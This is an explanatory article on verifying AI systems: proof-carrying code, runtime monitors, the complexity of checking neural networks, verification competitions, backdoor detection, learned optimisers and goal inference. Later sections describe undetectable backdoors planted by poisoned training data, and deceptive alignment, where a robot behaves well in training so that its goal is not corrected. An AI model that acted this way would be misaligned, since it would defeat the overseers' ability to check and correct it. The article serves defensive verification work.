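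Pérez-Acle lists the verifier for eBPF programs as a working example of this policy. These programs are small extensions that run inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, and the verifier admits only those it can prove safe. The share of safe programs that a sound check rejects depends on the quality of the check. In a test on tiny made-up machines, the crudest check rejected any machine with the forbidden act anywhere in its description. It passed 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

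### Making the creator supply the proof

A tool that has to find every proof itself will fail on many programs that a patient expert could prove safe. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) describe *proof-carrying code*, a method in which the program's producer supplies a formal proof that the program follows the receiver's rules. The receiver only has to check the proof, and doesn't need to trust the producer or know how the proof was found.

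The receiver first publishes a safety policy, which contains the logical rules that a proof may use, the facts that the receiver guarantees when the program starts, and a procedure that turns any program into a formula called the *safety predicate*. If the formula is true, the program follows the policy. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction. For every instruction that reads or writes memory, it adds the condition that the address is permitted, and for every branch, it records which conditions apply on which path.

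In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel lets a program change a data word only if a tag beside it is not zero. If the program tests the tag before writing, the condition to prove is "if the tag is not zero, this address is writable", which is one of the facts the kernel guarantees. If it skips the test, the condition becomes "this address is writable", which nobody can prove from the policy.

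The receiver of the program and its proof recomputes the formula from the code and checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula. If someone has altered the code, the formula will usually change and the old proof will no longer prove it. If the program and proof still pass the check after being altered, the program still satisfies the policy.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that run inside the kernel and pick out network packets for an application. Each filter was allowed to read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it ends. They wrote four filters by hand in machine language for the DEC Alpha processor.

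| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The part of the checker that validated proofs was about five pages of C code. Once a filter passed, it ran without further checks. On a recording of 200,000 packets, the filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalents in the standard system, which interpreted and checked each filter as it ran. They were also about 25% faster than filters with safety checks inserted into their code. The fourth filter made up for its checking time after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreted version, and after 28,000 compared with the version with inserted checks. On a network carrying about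 1,000 packets a second, that is roughly one second and half a minute.

No filter in the experiment had more than 47 instructions or contained a loop, and the policy covered memory and termination but not whether the filter picked the right packets. The prover, which Necula and Lee call a toy, found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds unless it got stuck, in which case a programmer had to add a new fact about arithmetic. An overseer must not let an untrusted creator add such facts, because one false axiom can be enough to prove anything. Kang and Kim therefore require the logical system to be consistent and fixed before anyone chooses the statement to prove.

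In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula explained that the producer must also supply an *invariant* for each loop, a statement that holds every time the program reaches a given point in it. The checker confirms that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it. In the scheduler, widening automatically found a usable invariant, that the load is some number. Harder properties need more informative invariants, and Necula considered finding them the main obstacle. He doubted that the approach would scale to realistic programs and had more hope for compilers that write a proof as they translate the code. AI systems that write proofs now offer another way to do the producer's work.

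The method also weakens Gumbau Mezquita's argument about supervision. He reasons that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor. But a checker written in a few pages of C can verify a proof that the programmer who wrote the checker could never have found, and people can check those pages. He replies, correctly, that the supplier loses every safe action whose proof is too long, but an overseer may accept that loss. The receiver still has to trust the safety policy and the hardware as well as the checker.

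### Which rules a machine can check

Rules (a) and (b) are properties of a single run. If a scheduler breaks one, a finite stretch of that run shows the violation, and nothing later can undo it. Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider of Cornell University showed that these are the only rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a run and stop it before a forbidden step. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a monitor, because the monitor only has to recognise that the next step is forbidden, without predicting what the program will do.

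A monitor can therefore enforce rule (a) on a program that no analysis could approve. But if a monitor halts the program that controls the cooling, the servers may overheat, whereas a program with a proof for rule (b) never needs to be halted for breaking it. No monitor can enforce certain rules about single runs, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", because at any moment the answer may still be on its way. Owners can often replace such a rule with a deadline, which a monitor can enforce.

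The overseer can simplify rule (d), which forbids handing the work to anything free of the other rules, to "never start a program that the checker has not passed". Although rule (d) concerns other programs, the simplified rule is again a property of a single run, and it binds every later generation if the checker applies the same condition to each new program. It also answers part of Gumbau Mezquita's argument about self-modifying systems. He proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always predict whether the next version will still be safe. The overseer doesn't have to predict this if each new version has to wait for its own check. However, waiting causes delay, and the checker will reject some versions that were safe.

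Secrecy is different, because no single run can show a leak. Suppose that the data centre publishes its total load on a public page, which must reveal nothing about one customer's confidential workload. If the page reads 42% in one run and 43% in another that differs only in the confidential workload, it leaks information about that workload. Michael Clarkson and Schneider named rules about sets of runs *hyperproperties*. A monitor that sees only the actual run cannot decide whether the program breaks such a rule, because it would have to compare that run with one that never happened.

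Analyzing the program's text can still help. One method is to combine two copies of the program into a single larger program, give the copies different secrets, and try to prove that their public outputs always match. A simpler method is to mark the secret and everything the program computes from it, then reject the program if anything marked reaches the public page. This is sound if the tool also marks values that depend on the secret through branches, but it rejects some safe programs, such as one that publishes the secret multiplied by zero.

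Pérez-Acle shows that secrecy is also harder to check in theory. Running a program eventually reveals any forbidden outside contact. But no procedure can confirm every leak of a secret, and none can confirm that a program is leak-free in every case where it is. If one run publishes a value and the other has gone silent, nobody can tell by waiting whether the silent run is finished or just slow. Across all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language, sound methods reached a verdict on forbidden contact for 98.2%. For secrecy, they reached one for only 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known. These figures ignore timing, which can also leak a secret in practice.

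The first obstacle to checking rule (c), which forbids misleading the operators, is that it has no agreed formal definition. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that have been defined. Großmann sees the same difficulty with intentions, because almost any harmful result can later count as unintended if nobody specifies the intention before the outcome. The owners can still check that the program logs every command before sending it, since this is a safety property like rules (a) and (b). But a program that passes this check can still mislead the operators, for example by burying one important command among thousands of trivial ones, so a proof about the log should not count as proof that the program obeys rule (c).

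### Safety by construction

An overseer can limit what the creator is able to build instead of analysing finished programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI meets a given standard. They propose starting from a finite set of components proved to meet the standard, and combining them only by operations proved to preserve it. A creator can build infinitely many systems this way, and all of them meet the standard.

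This works well for rule (a). If the creator's language has no statement for opening a connection and none of the approved components can open one, no program built from them can either. Rule (b) is harder to guarantee for combinations, because controllers that each keep to the limit can exceed it together. The method then needs an extra rule for combining controllers, such as requiring them all to send their requests through one component that enforces the limit on the total.

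Melo and colleagues also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. If a system always stops and takes inputs of fixed length, a tool could try every input, but this is rarely practical. A control network that reads ten sensors of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, a trusted function that checks each output as the system produces it and replaces any that fails with a harmless default. The filter guarantees that every output meets the standard, whatever system produced it, but it takes extra computing time and may reduce accuracy.

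Gumbau Mezquita objects that being finite and certain to stop is not enough, because no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations, and even one fixed configuration can be impractically hard to check. The objection is fair against a claim about every possible AI, but it matters less to an overseer with one artefact to approve, and the filter avoids it by judging one output at a time. The filter is limited by the function that judges those outputs. This function takes a line or two of code for rule (b), but for rule (c) it would need the definition that nobody has. It must also remember earlier outputs if a series can be harmful when each output looks harmless on its own.

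## Theorems about checking trained networks

The data centre's control network avoids the difficulty behind Rice's theorem because it always stops. It is a *feedforward network*, which passes its inputs through a fixed number of layers, each doing a fixed amount of arithmetic. Checking it is therefore possible in principle, but *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) notes that the check may take far too long. The same is true of a network that feeds its output back into itself, if it stops after a set number of rounds.

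Without that limit, the advantage disappears. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), a network only four *neurons* (the units that make up a layer) wide can carry out any computation if it runs repeatedly on its own output with exact arithmetic. The control network runs in a loop, because its settings affect the temperatures it reads next, but rule (b) concerns only each single change it commands.

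### The cost of an exact answer

Most results here concern networks built from *ReLUs*, functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if anyone who has a solution can quickly confirm it. Here the solution is an input that violates the property, and the overseer confirms it by running the network once. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves all cases of such a problem (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

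The proof translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the question is whether all the conditions can hold at once. Write 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. For a condition on statements $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, a single ReLU is enough to compute

$$y = 1-\max(0,\;1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

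which is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results for all *n* conditions. The total reaches *n* only if some choice of inputs satisfies every condition. An overseer with a fast, exact way to decide whether the output can reach *n* could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly. Katz and colleagues add a few more ReLUs to deal with inputs that lie between 0 and 1.

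Checking a network remains hard even when either its depth or its width is small. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness for networks with just one layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves it for deep networks of width four. A revised version of the first paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also repairs a gap in earlier arguments that the problem is in NP. Those arguments had not ruled out that every rule-breaking input might take impractically many digits to write down.

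NP-completeness alone does not determine how long an exact check must take. To estimate that time, computer scientists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of statements. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Katz and colleagues' theorem still stands because it does not use the hypothesis, and P ≠ NP remains open. But the refutation removes the usual reason for thinking that every exact verifier must take exponential time on its worst cases.

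Katz and colleagues' translation of 3-SAT problems into networks doesn't provide a faster verifier, which would need a translation from networks to 3-SAT. Expressing all of a network's arithmetic as true-or-false statements can enlarge the problem so much that verification is no faster.

### Transformers

The data-centre agent is a language model, and most language models are *transformers*. In a transformer, each position in a text can look up information at other positions, a step called attention. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified kind in which each position looks up exactly one other. They ask whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. For the agent, "accepts" could mean "issues a command that contacts an outside machine".

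Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this problem is *EXPSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. Their proof relies on a small transformer's ability to check whether a text counts upwards correctly. At each number, attention finds the previous number and confirms that the new one is larger by one. By combining such counts, they construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with *n* but whose shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. For *n* = 8 that is about 10⁷⁷ symbols, so testing could not find the text. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is equally hard. An overseer would face that problem if the creator submitted a compressed copy of an agent that had already passed.

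This result does not depend on P ≠ NP or on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because computer scientists have proved that some problems in EXPSPACE have no fast algorithm. Bergsträßer and colleagues also estimate that the problem takes double exponential time, which does rest on an unproved assumption. The refutation concerns 3-SAT and does not settle whether that assumption is true.

The assumption that texts can have any length matters more for an agent in use. Real language models have a *context window*, a maximum length of text they can read. If the window is a million symbols, a trigger of 10⁷⁷ symbols cannot occur. Any text that breaks the rule is then short enough for the overseer to confirm by running the model, which brings the problem back into NP. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot count as high. They prove that one restriction on which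 positions attention may choose lowers the worst-case complexity, although the bound still allows exponential time.

### A claim about alignment in general

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues from results like these that no check of an AI system's alignment can be sound, complete and fast at once. One of the two supporting theorems relies on P ≠ NP for feedforward networks and on Rice's theorem for designs that can carry out any computation, and neither part requires the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Agarwal notes that deployed language models fall under the NP-hardness result because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. Like Rice's theorem, this theorem allows a sound check that rejects some good artefacts.

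Agarwal's other theorem is meant to hold even if P = NP. A fast check can try only finitely many inputs, so a bad system could agree with a good one on all of them. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. An aligned system with threshold 0.04 and a misaligned one with threshold 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers. But this argument applies only to an overseer who has to rely on the system's answers, because one with white-box access can read the threshold.

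Agarwal's experiment shows how much white-box access helps. A network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Interval analysis, the method that checked the scheduler in the previous section, certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region. Each box contains infinitely many inputs, and the method tried none of them individually. For boxes covering 64% or more, the result was inconclusive. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the theorem predicts, but the experiment can't establish that. A more precise method might have certified more, and the network may break the rule in places, since it was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

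### Proving the 5% limit by hand

Suppose that the control network works under the same conditions as the scheduler, so that rule (b) again limits each change to 5 percentage points. Take a tiny network that only raises loads. Its input is the gap *g* between the target and the current load, from 0 to 100, and it has two neurons:

$$a=\max(0,g),\qquad b=\max(0,g-50),\qquad \text{step}=0.1a-0.1b$$

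The step grows with the gap until it reaches 5 at a gap of 50. Beyond that, the second neuron cancels further growth, so the step stays at 5 and the network obeys the rule.

Interval analysis fails to prove this. It gives a range of 0 to 100 for *a* and 0 to 50 for *b*, so its upper bound on the step is 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 0 = 10. But *a* can never be 100 while *b* is 0. As with the second scheduler, the analysis includes this impossible case because it bounds *a* and *b* separately.

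One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If the gap *g* is at most 50, then *b* is 0 and the step is 0.1*g*, which is at most 5. If the gap is larger, then *b* is *g* − 50 and the step is 0.1*g* − 0.1(*g* − 50), which is exactly 5. This proves the rule, but every ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases. A network with 300 such ReLUs could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

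Another remedy is to replace the bent curve of a ReLU with a straight line that never rises above it. For any slope *α* between 0 and 1, *b* is at least *α*(*g* − 50), and therefore

$$\text{step}\;\le\;0.1g-0.1\alpha(g-50)\;\le\;10-5\alpha$$

The bound is 10 with *α* = 0, as before, and 5 with *α* = 1, which proves the rule without splitting. A second line that never falls below the curve gives the lower bound.

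| Method | Smallest possible step | Largest possible step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −5 | 10 | Reject |
| Straight lines, *α* = 0 | 0 | 10 | Reject |
| Straight lines, *α* = 1 | 0 | 5 | Pass |
| Two cases | 0 | 5 | Pass |

The best verifiers combine these methods. They search automatically for good slopes, and they split into cases only where the lines are too loose.

### What current verifiers manage

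Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues then checked 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, for instance, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The proofs stayed manageable because most ReLUs never had to be split into separate active and inactive cases.

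Researchers now compare such tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank 13 tools on 30 sets of problems, with 3,618 problems in total on 553 networks and a time limit for each problem. The previous round had seven ranked tools and 25 sets of problems, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool called α,β-CROWN won both times, using the adjustable slopes and case splits described above. The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, came from a two-person team that had Claude Code, a coding agent, write it over two months, so an overseer who relied on it would be checking one AI-made artefact with another.

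The networks in the 2026 competition varied widely in size. In this selection, *parameters* are the weights and other numbers set by training:

| Task of the network | Inputs that vary | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 30 | 4,000 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 13,000 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Running a power system | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 |
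| Generating images of the road ahead | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million |
| Classifying images with a large network | 150,000 | 138 million |

These are the sizes that the tools attempted, and a tool that ran out of time scored nothing on that problem. The number of parameters also doesn't measure how much a proof covers. In a typical image problem, the tool has to show that small changes to one picture cannot change its label, which leaves every other picture unchecked. The collision-avoidance problems cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds. Rule (b) for a control network with ten sensors is more like those, so it is a realistic target for today's tools. The data-centre agent is not a realistic target, because transformers are still largely out of reach of verification tools, according to Bergsträßer and colleagues.

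The overseer also needs to know what a "verified" result from a given tool means. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a tool that wrongly reports a rule as proved loses points only if another tool finds an input that breaks the rule. One entrant, SobolBox, bases its positive verdicts on sampled outputs, and its developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound. Another, NNV, includes a method for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Neither kind of verdict would be enough if the owners wanted a proof of rule (b).

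Rounding also causes problems. Earlier competitions tolerated small numerical discrepancies, so one tool could prove that a network obeyed a rule while another found a violation, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require any input offered as a violation to satisfy the specification exactly, and they give a separate label to violations that depend on an output tolerance of 0.0001. Many verification algorithms still assume exact arithmetic. The two-neuron network, whose step reaches exactly 5, might slightly exceed the limit on real hardware. The overseer can avoid this by demanding a limit of 4.99.

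The tools are also beginning to cover more kinds of rules. A specification format introduced in 2026 can express properties that involve two different networks or several runs of one network, as secrecy does. An overseer could use it to ask whether a retrained control network ever differs from the approved one by more than a set amount. Another entrant, CORA, can analyse a controller together with a mathematical model of the system it controls. This could help with rules about future temperatures if the model describes the building accurately.

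### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

These tools treat a network as arithmetic and work without information about what its parts are for. Someone who knows what the parts do can sometimes write a much shorter proof. Katz and colleagues give the example of a network with two hidden neurons that computes max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*). One neuron handles positive inputs and the other negative ones, so the output always equals the input. Likewise, someone who notices that the second neuron in the control example cancels the first beyond a gap of 50 can see why the step never exceeds 5.

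Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They wrote 102 proof strategies, each guaranteeing a minimum accuracy. Strategies that used more knowledge of the mechanism tended to give shorter proofs, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was noise. Where the explanation fitted the weights only approximately, the proof had to allow for the worst possible error, and these allowances added up across steps. A minimum accuracy below 100% is also not enough for rule (b), since the remaining inputs could all break it. For now the approach is promising for small models but helps little with the agent.

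### Hidden triggers

A creator might also build a model that obeys every rule until its input meets a particular condition, called a *hidden trigger*. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant some triggers that no efficient auditor can detect, even with white-box access. Whether an overseer faces this problem depends on how much control the creator had over the training.

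Many known attacks on language models use only *poisoned data*: the attacker adds training examples that pair inputs containing the trigger with the bad response. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a trigger installed in this way cannot be much harder to reconstruct than it was to install. Write *V*(*x*) = 1 if input *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Suppose that the creator trains a model on a set *S* of examples labelled according to *V*. On new inputs, the finished model fails to react to a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and wrongly reacts to a share $\varepsilon_0$ of harmless inputs. Now define *h*(*x*) as 1 if this model gives the bad response to *x*, and 0 otherwise. Kaneko's lemma states that *h* is itself a learned detector for the trigger, with

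$$\Pr[h(x)\neq V(x)]\;\le\;\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

The proof relies on the model having learned about *V* only from the labels in *S*. If the model reacts to the right inputs, it learned to recognise them from those labels, so an overseer with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and obtain an equally good detector. If no efficient method can learn the trigger from examples, the creator's training can't learn it either, and the attack fails. A secret key does not help the creator, because the overseer can read a key that is part of the input, and a key in the weights got there only through the labels.

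Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One type of trigger was easy to learn, since it depended on whether the number in a single secret position was at least 512. The other depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The creator trained a model to give the bad response to triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same original model to answer yes or no to whether an input was a trigger. Both had the same number of examples. A second test used three published attacks whose triggers are more natural features of text. With 10,000 trigger examples, the results were as follows, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve:

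| Trigger | Creator's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret combination of all 16 numbers | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

In every row, the creator and the defender either both succeed or both fail. For the trigger that used all 16 numbers, the creator's models were 82% to 87% accurate on their own training examples but no better than chance on new ones, because they had memorised the examples without finding the rule. The defender's task also differed slightly from the creator's, so the experiment tests more than the lemma, which only requires the defender to repeat the creator's training.

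The overseer's main difficulty is getting labelled examples. Kaneko studied this with triggers that required up to ten particular strings to appear together. When the defender received correct labels, both sides needed about the same number of examples to reach 95% accuracy. Without those labels, the defender used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the model for likely triggers, and labelled each candidate by the model's reaction. The defender then needed no extra examples for triggers of one or two strings, but roughly three times as many for three to eight strings. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

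Before an artefact has run, an overseer has no past incidents to collect examples from, so they would depend on this kind of search. If the trigger is rare and complicated, the search may find nothing, and then the lemma does not help. Reconstructing a trigger is also a different task from discovering that one exists.

### Defence without finding the trigger

An overseer may be able to make a trigger harmless without knowing what it is. Kaneko describes later work by Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) that removes triggers without detecting them. As a simple example, suppose an artefact should multiply its input by a fixed number and return the remainder after division by 1,024, but gives wrong answers on a secret 1% of inputs. To get the answer for *x*, the overseer picks a random number *r*, runs the artefact on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first, with all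 sums wrapping around at 1,024. If both answers are correct, the difference is the correct answer for *x*.

Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so the chance that either is among the bad ones is at most 2%. Taking the majority of three attempts lowers the chance of a wrong result to about 0.1%, even if *x* itself was the trigger. But the method works only if the correct function has a simple known structure. The right answer to an operator's question has no such structure, so an overseer could not protect the data-centre agent this way.

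Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study when an overseer can recognise a trigger as it arrives. As Kaneko summarises their results, the creator may choose the artefact's function directly from some class of functions, without training it. Defence is feasible if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in that class from examples. Roughly speaking, the overseer can train a fresh copy on ordinary inputs, using the artefact's own answers as labels. Ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the artefact's response to it, and the overseer can flag any input on which the two disagree. For the much larger class of all circuits of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues prove under a cryptographic assumption that no efficient defence works in general. This gives the owners another reason to ask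 for the simplest artefact that can do the job.

Another defence is to limit how the creator can influence the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring the trainer to prove that it ran an agreed training procedure, with random numbers that the client supplied or could verify. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the method does not yet suit a creator whose expertise is needed to design the training. For the fine-tuned agent, the owners could ask the creator for its examples and run a standard procedure themselves. The creator could then plant a trigger only through the data, and the overseer would already hold every poisoned example. The overseer would still have to recognise the bad responses among the good ones. Kaneko's theorem also does not cover training inputs that a creator has tuned to carry a secret.

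## Arguments that a learned optimiser is the hardest thing to check

A creator that plants a hidden trigger knows what its artefact will do. But training can also produce a network that breaks a rule without anyone planning it, because the network searches for ways to reach a goal that is slightly wrong. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this danger.

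*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines a learned optimiser as a model that searches among options when it runs, regardless of what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because only its designer searched for anything. Most image classifiers are similar, since training has shaped them to make few errors but they compare no options when they run. If training instead produces a network that does its own searching, there are two objectives. The *training goal* is the score training uses to select weights, and the *learned goal* is the score the finished network uses to select actions.

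Programmers write the training goal, but nobody writes the learned goal. With *θ* for the weights and *π* for the policy, the rule by which the network acts, Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relationship as

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{training}}(\pi_\theta)\bigr],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{learned}}(\pi\mid\theta)\bigr]$$

Training scores only the policy, so any learned goal that leads to good behaviour on the training examples can earn a good score. Suppose a network learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the network may still navigate skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

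Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of when training favours search. Let *P* be the total effort spent on training and *N* the number of situations that each need a different policy. If the network does *x* units of searching on the spot, and building that ability costs *f*(*x*) units of training, each situation benefits from

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose *f*(*x*) = 100*x*. A unit of search then uses training effort that would otherwise have given each situation 100/*N*, so search is the better use of that effort when there are more than 100 situations. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on many questionable assumptions. Still, it suggests that a control network for one building is less likely to be a learned optimiser than an agent that meets new requests every day. This is a reason to keep an artefact's task narrow. In 2019 they argued from theory alone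 and thought that no existing system was dangerous in this way. Later experiments have found some planning inside networks.

### Looking for a disposition

An overseer who checks the scheduler against rule (a) can look for a statement that opens a connection. The fine-tuned agent could break the rule without containing anything like that, because its ordinary skills are enough if its search finds a plan that involves an outside machine and that plan scores best. The overseer therefore has to find out how the agent would choose in situations that haven't arisen yet.

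Search in ordinary code is much easier to check than a learned optimiser. Suppose the scheduler compares 10,000 timetables and picks the one that scores best. Its code lists the moves it may consider and contains the formula that ranks the timetables. If no listed move contacts an outside machine, rule (a) holds for whichever timetable it picks. With a learned optimiser, the overseer has no such list or formula to read.

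This also makes rule (d), the ban on unconstrained helpers, harder to check. In the essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which develops ideas of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Hubinger points out that a model with the right goal may still run a search that produces something with a different goal. A deceptive model could also deliberately choose a search method that tends to produce successors with its own goal.

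### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose the agent maximises the percentage saved on the electricity bill, minus a fixed penalty for each contact with an outside machine. Training set this penalty at 100 points in one version of the agent and 1 point in another. In the overseer's trials, the agent can save 10% without contacting an outside machine or 10.5% by contacting one. Later, in real use, a better price forecast raises the saving with contact to 12%.

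| Situation | Price of a contact | Score for staying inside | Score for outside contact | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 100 | 10 | −89.5 | Inside |
| Trial | 1 | 10 | 9.5 | Inside |
| Real use | 100 | 10 | −88 | Inside |
| Real use | 1 | 10 | 11 | Outside |

The two versions behave identically in every trial, however many the overseer runs. A trial that offered two extra points for breaking rule (a) would expose the version with a penalty of 1, but not one with a penalty of 3. A clean trial shows only that the penalty is larger than the gain on offer. To show that the agent treats rule (a) as a constraint, rather than as a penalty to weigh against gains, the overseer would have to offer close to the largest gain possible. But an agent might recognise an offer to cut the bill by 99% as a test.

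Richer training data may not solve this. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, and the lamp always comes on ten seconds later. A network that values button presses behaves exactly like one that values light. The reward arrives with the light, so the data show which goal is right. But training selects networks by their behaviour, which is the same in both cases.

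An auditor can at least estimate how much doubt remains. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to the goals that could explain it. They collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, with *o*⁺ from the model under audit and *o*⁻ from the version before the training in question. They assume that the model's goal is a weighted sum of features *φ* of the text, with unknown weights *θ*, and that the probability of preferring *o*⁺ is

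$$P(o^+\succ o^-\mid\theta)=\sigma\bigl(\alpha\,\theta^{\top}[\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)]\bigr)$$

where *σ* converts any number into a probability and *α* is a constant. The auditor starts with a wide range of possible weights and uses Bayes' theorem to narrow it as the pairs come in. The result is a range of goals with a probability for each.

Bou and colleagues tested this mainly on models they had trained to write less toxic text, so they knew the true goal. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, inference identified the preferred reply 76.0% of the time with one round and 75.2% with five successive rounds. Yet the log-determinant, a measure of how wide a range of goals is left, fell from −196 to −897, which an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same range whether the same pairs arrive in one batch or five, so the narrowing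 must come from extra data or from the method's approximations.

Bou and colleagues then trained new models on the inferred goals. The model trained on the first-round goal avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". From the second round onwards, the models wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true goal. The remaining doubt also helped detect altered prompts. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the spread of possible scores separated the altered cases from the rest with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a standard toxicity score.

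The largest model in these tests had 8 billion parameters, and replies were about 20 tokens long. A weighted sum of features may also be too simple to describe an agent's goal, in which case the range can narrow around a wrong answer. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between the goal that perfect inference from behaviour would recover and the goal the network actually uses. The two can differ if the network behaves differently while somebody is checking it, and better statistics can't remove this limit.

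### Good behaviour because of the check

Testing works reasonably well against a model that misbehaves purely at random. Suppose the agent breaks a rule with the same unknown probability on every task, and the overseer starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely. After *m* clean trials, the chance of at least one violation in the next *n* tasks is

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million trials without a violation, the chance of a violation is 0.1% over the next thousand tasks and 50% over the next million. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* works through this case and stresses that such a calculation requires the trials and the real tasks to come from the same distribution. The calculation fails if the model can tell trials from real tasks and behaves differently as a result.

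Hubinger and colleagues use an example to explain why a model might do that. A robot moves on a small grid for five episodes, two in training and three in use. The training goal is to reach corner A, but the robot's learned goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over all five episodes. If it goes to B during training, the training process changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, its goal stays the same and it can reach B three times. A robot that knows all this will therefore behave perfectly in training to keep its goal from being changed. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

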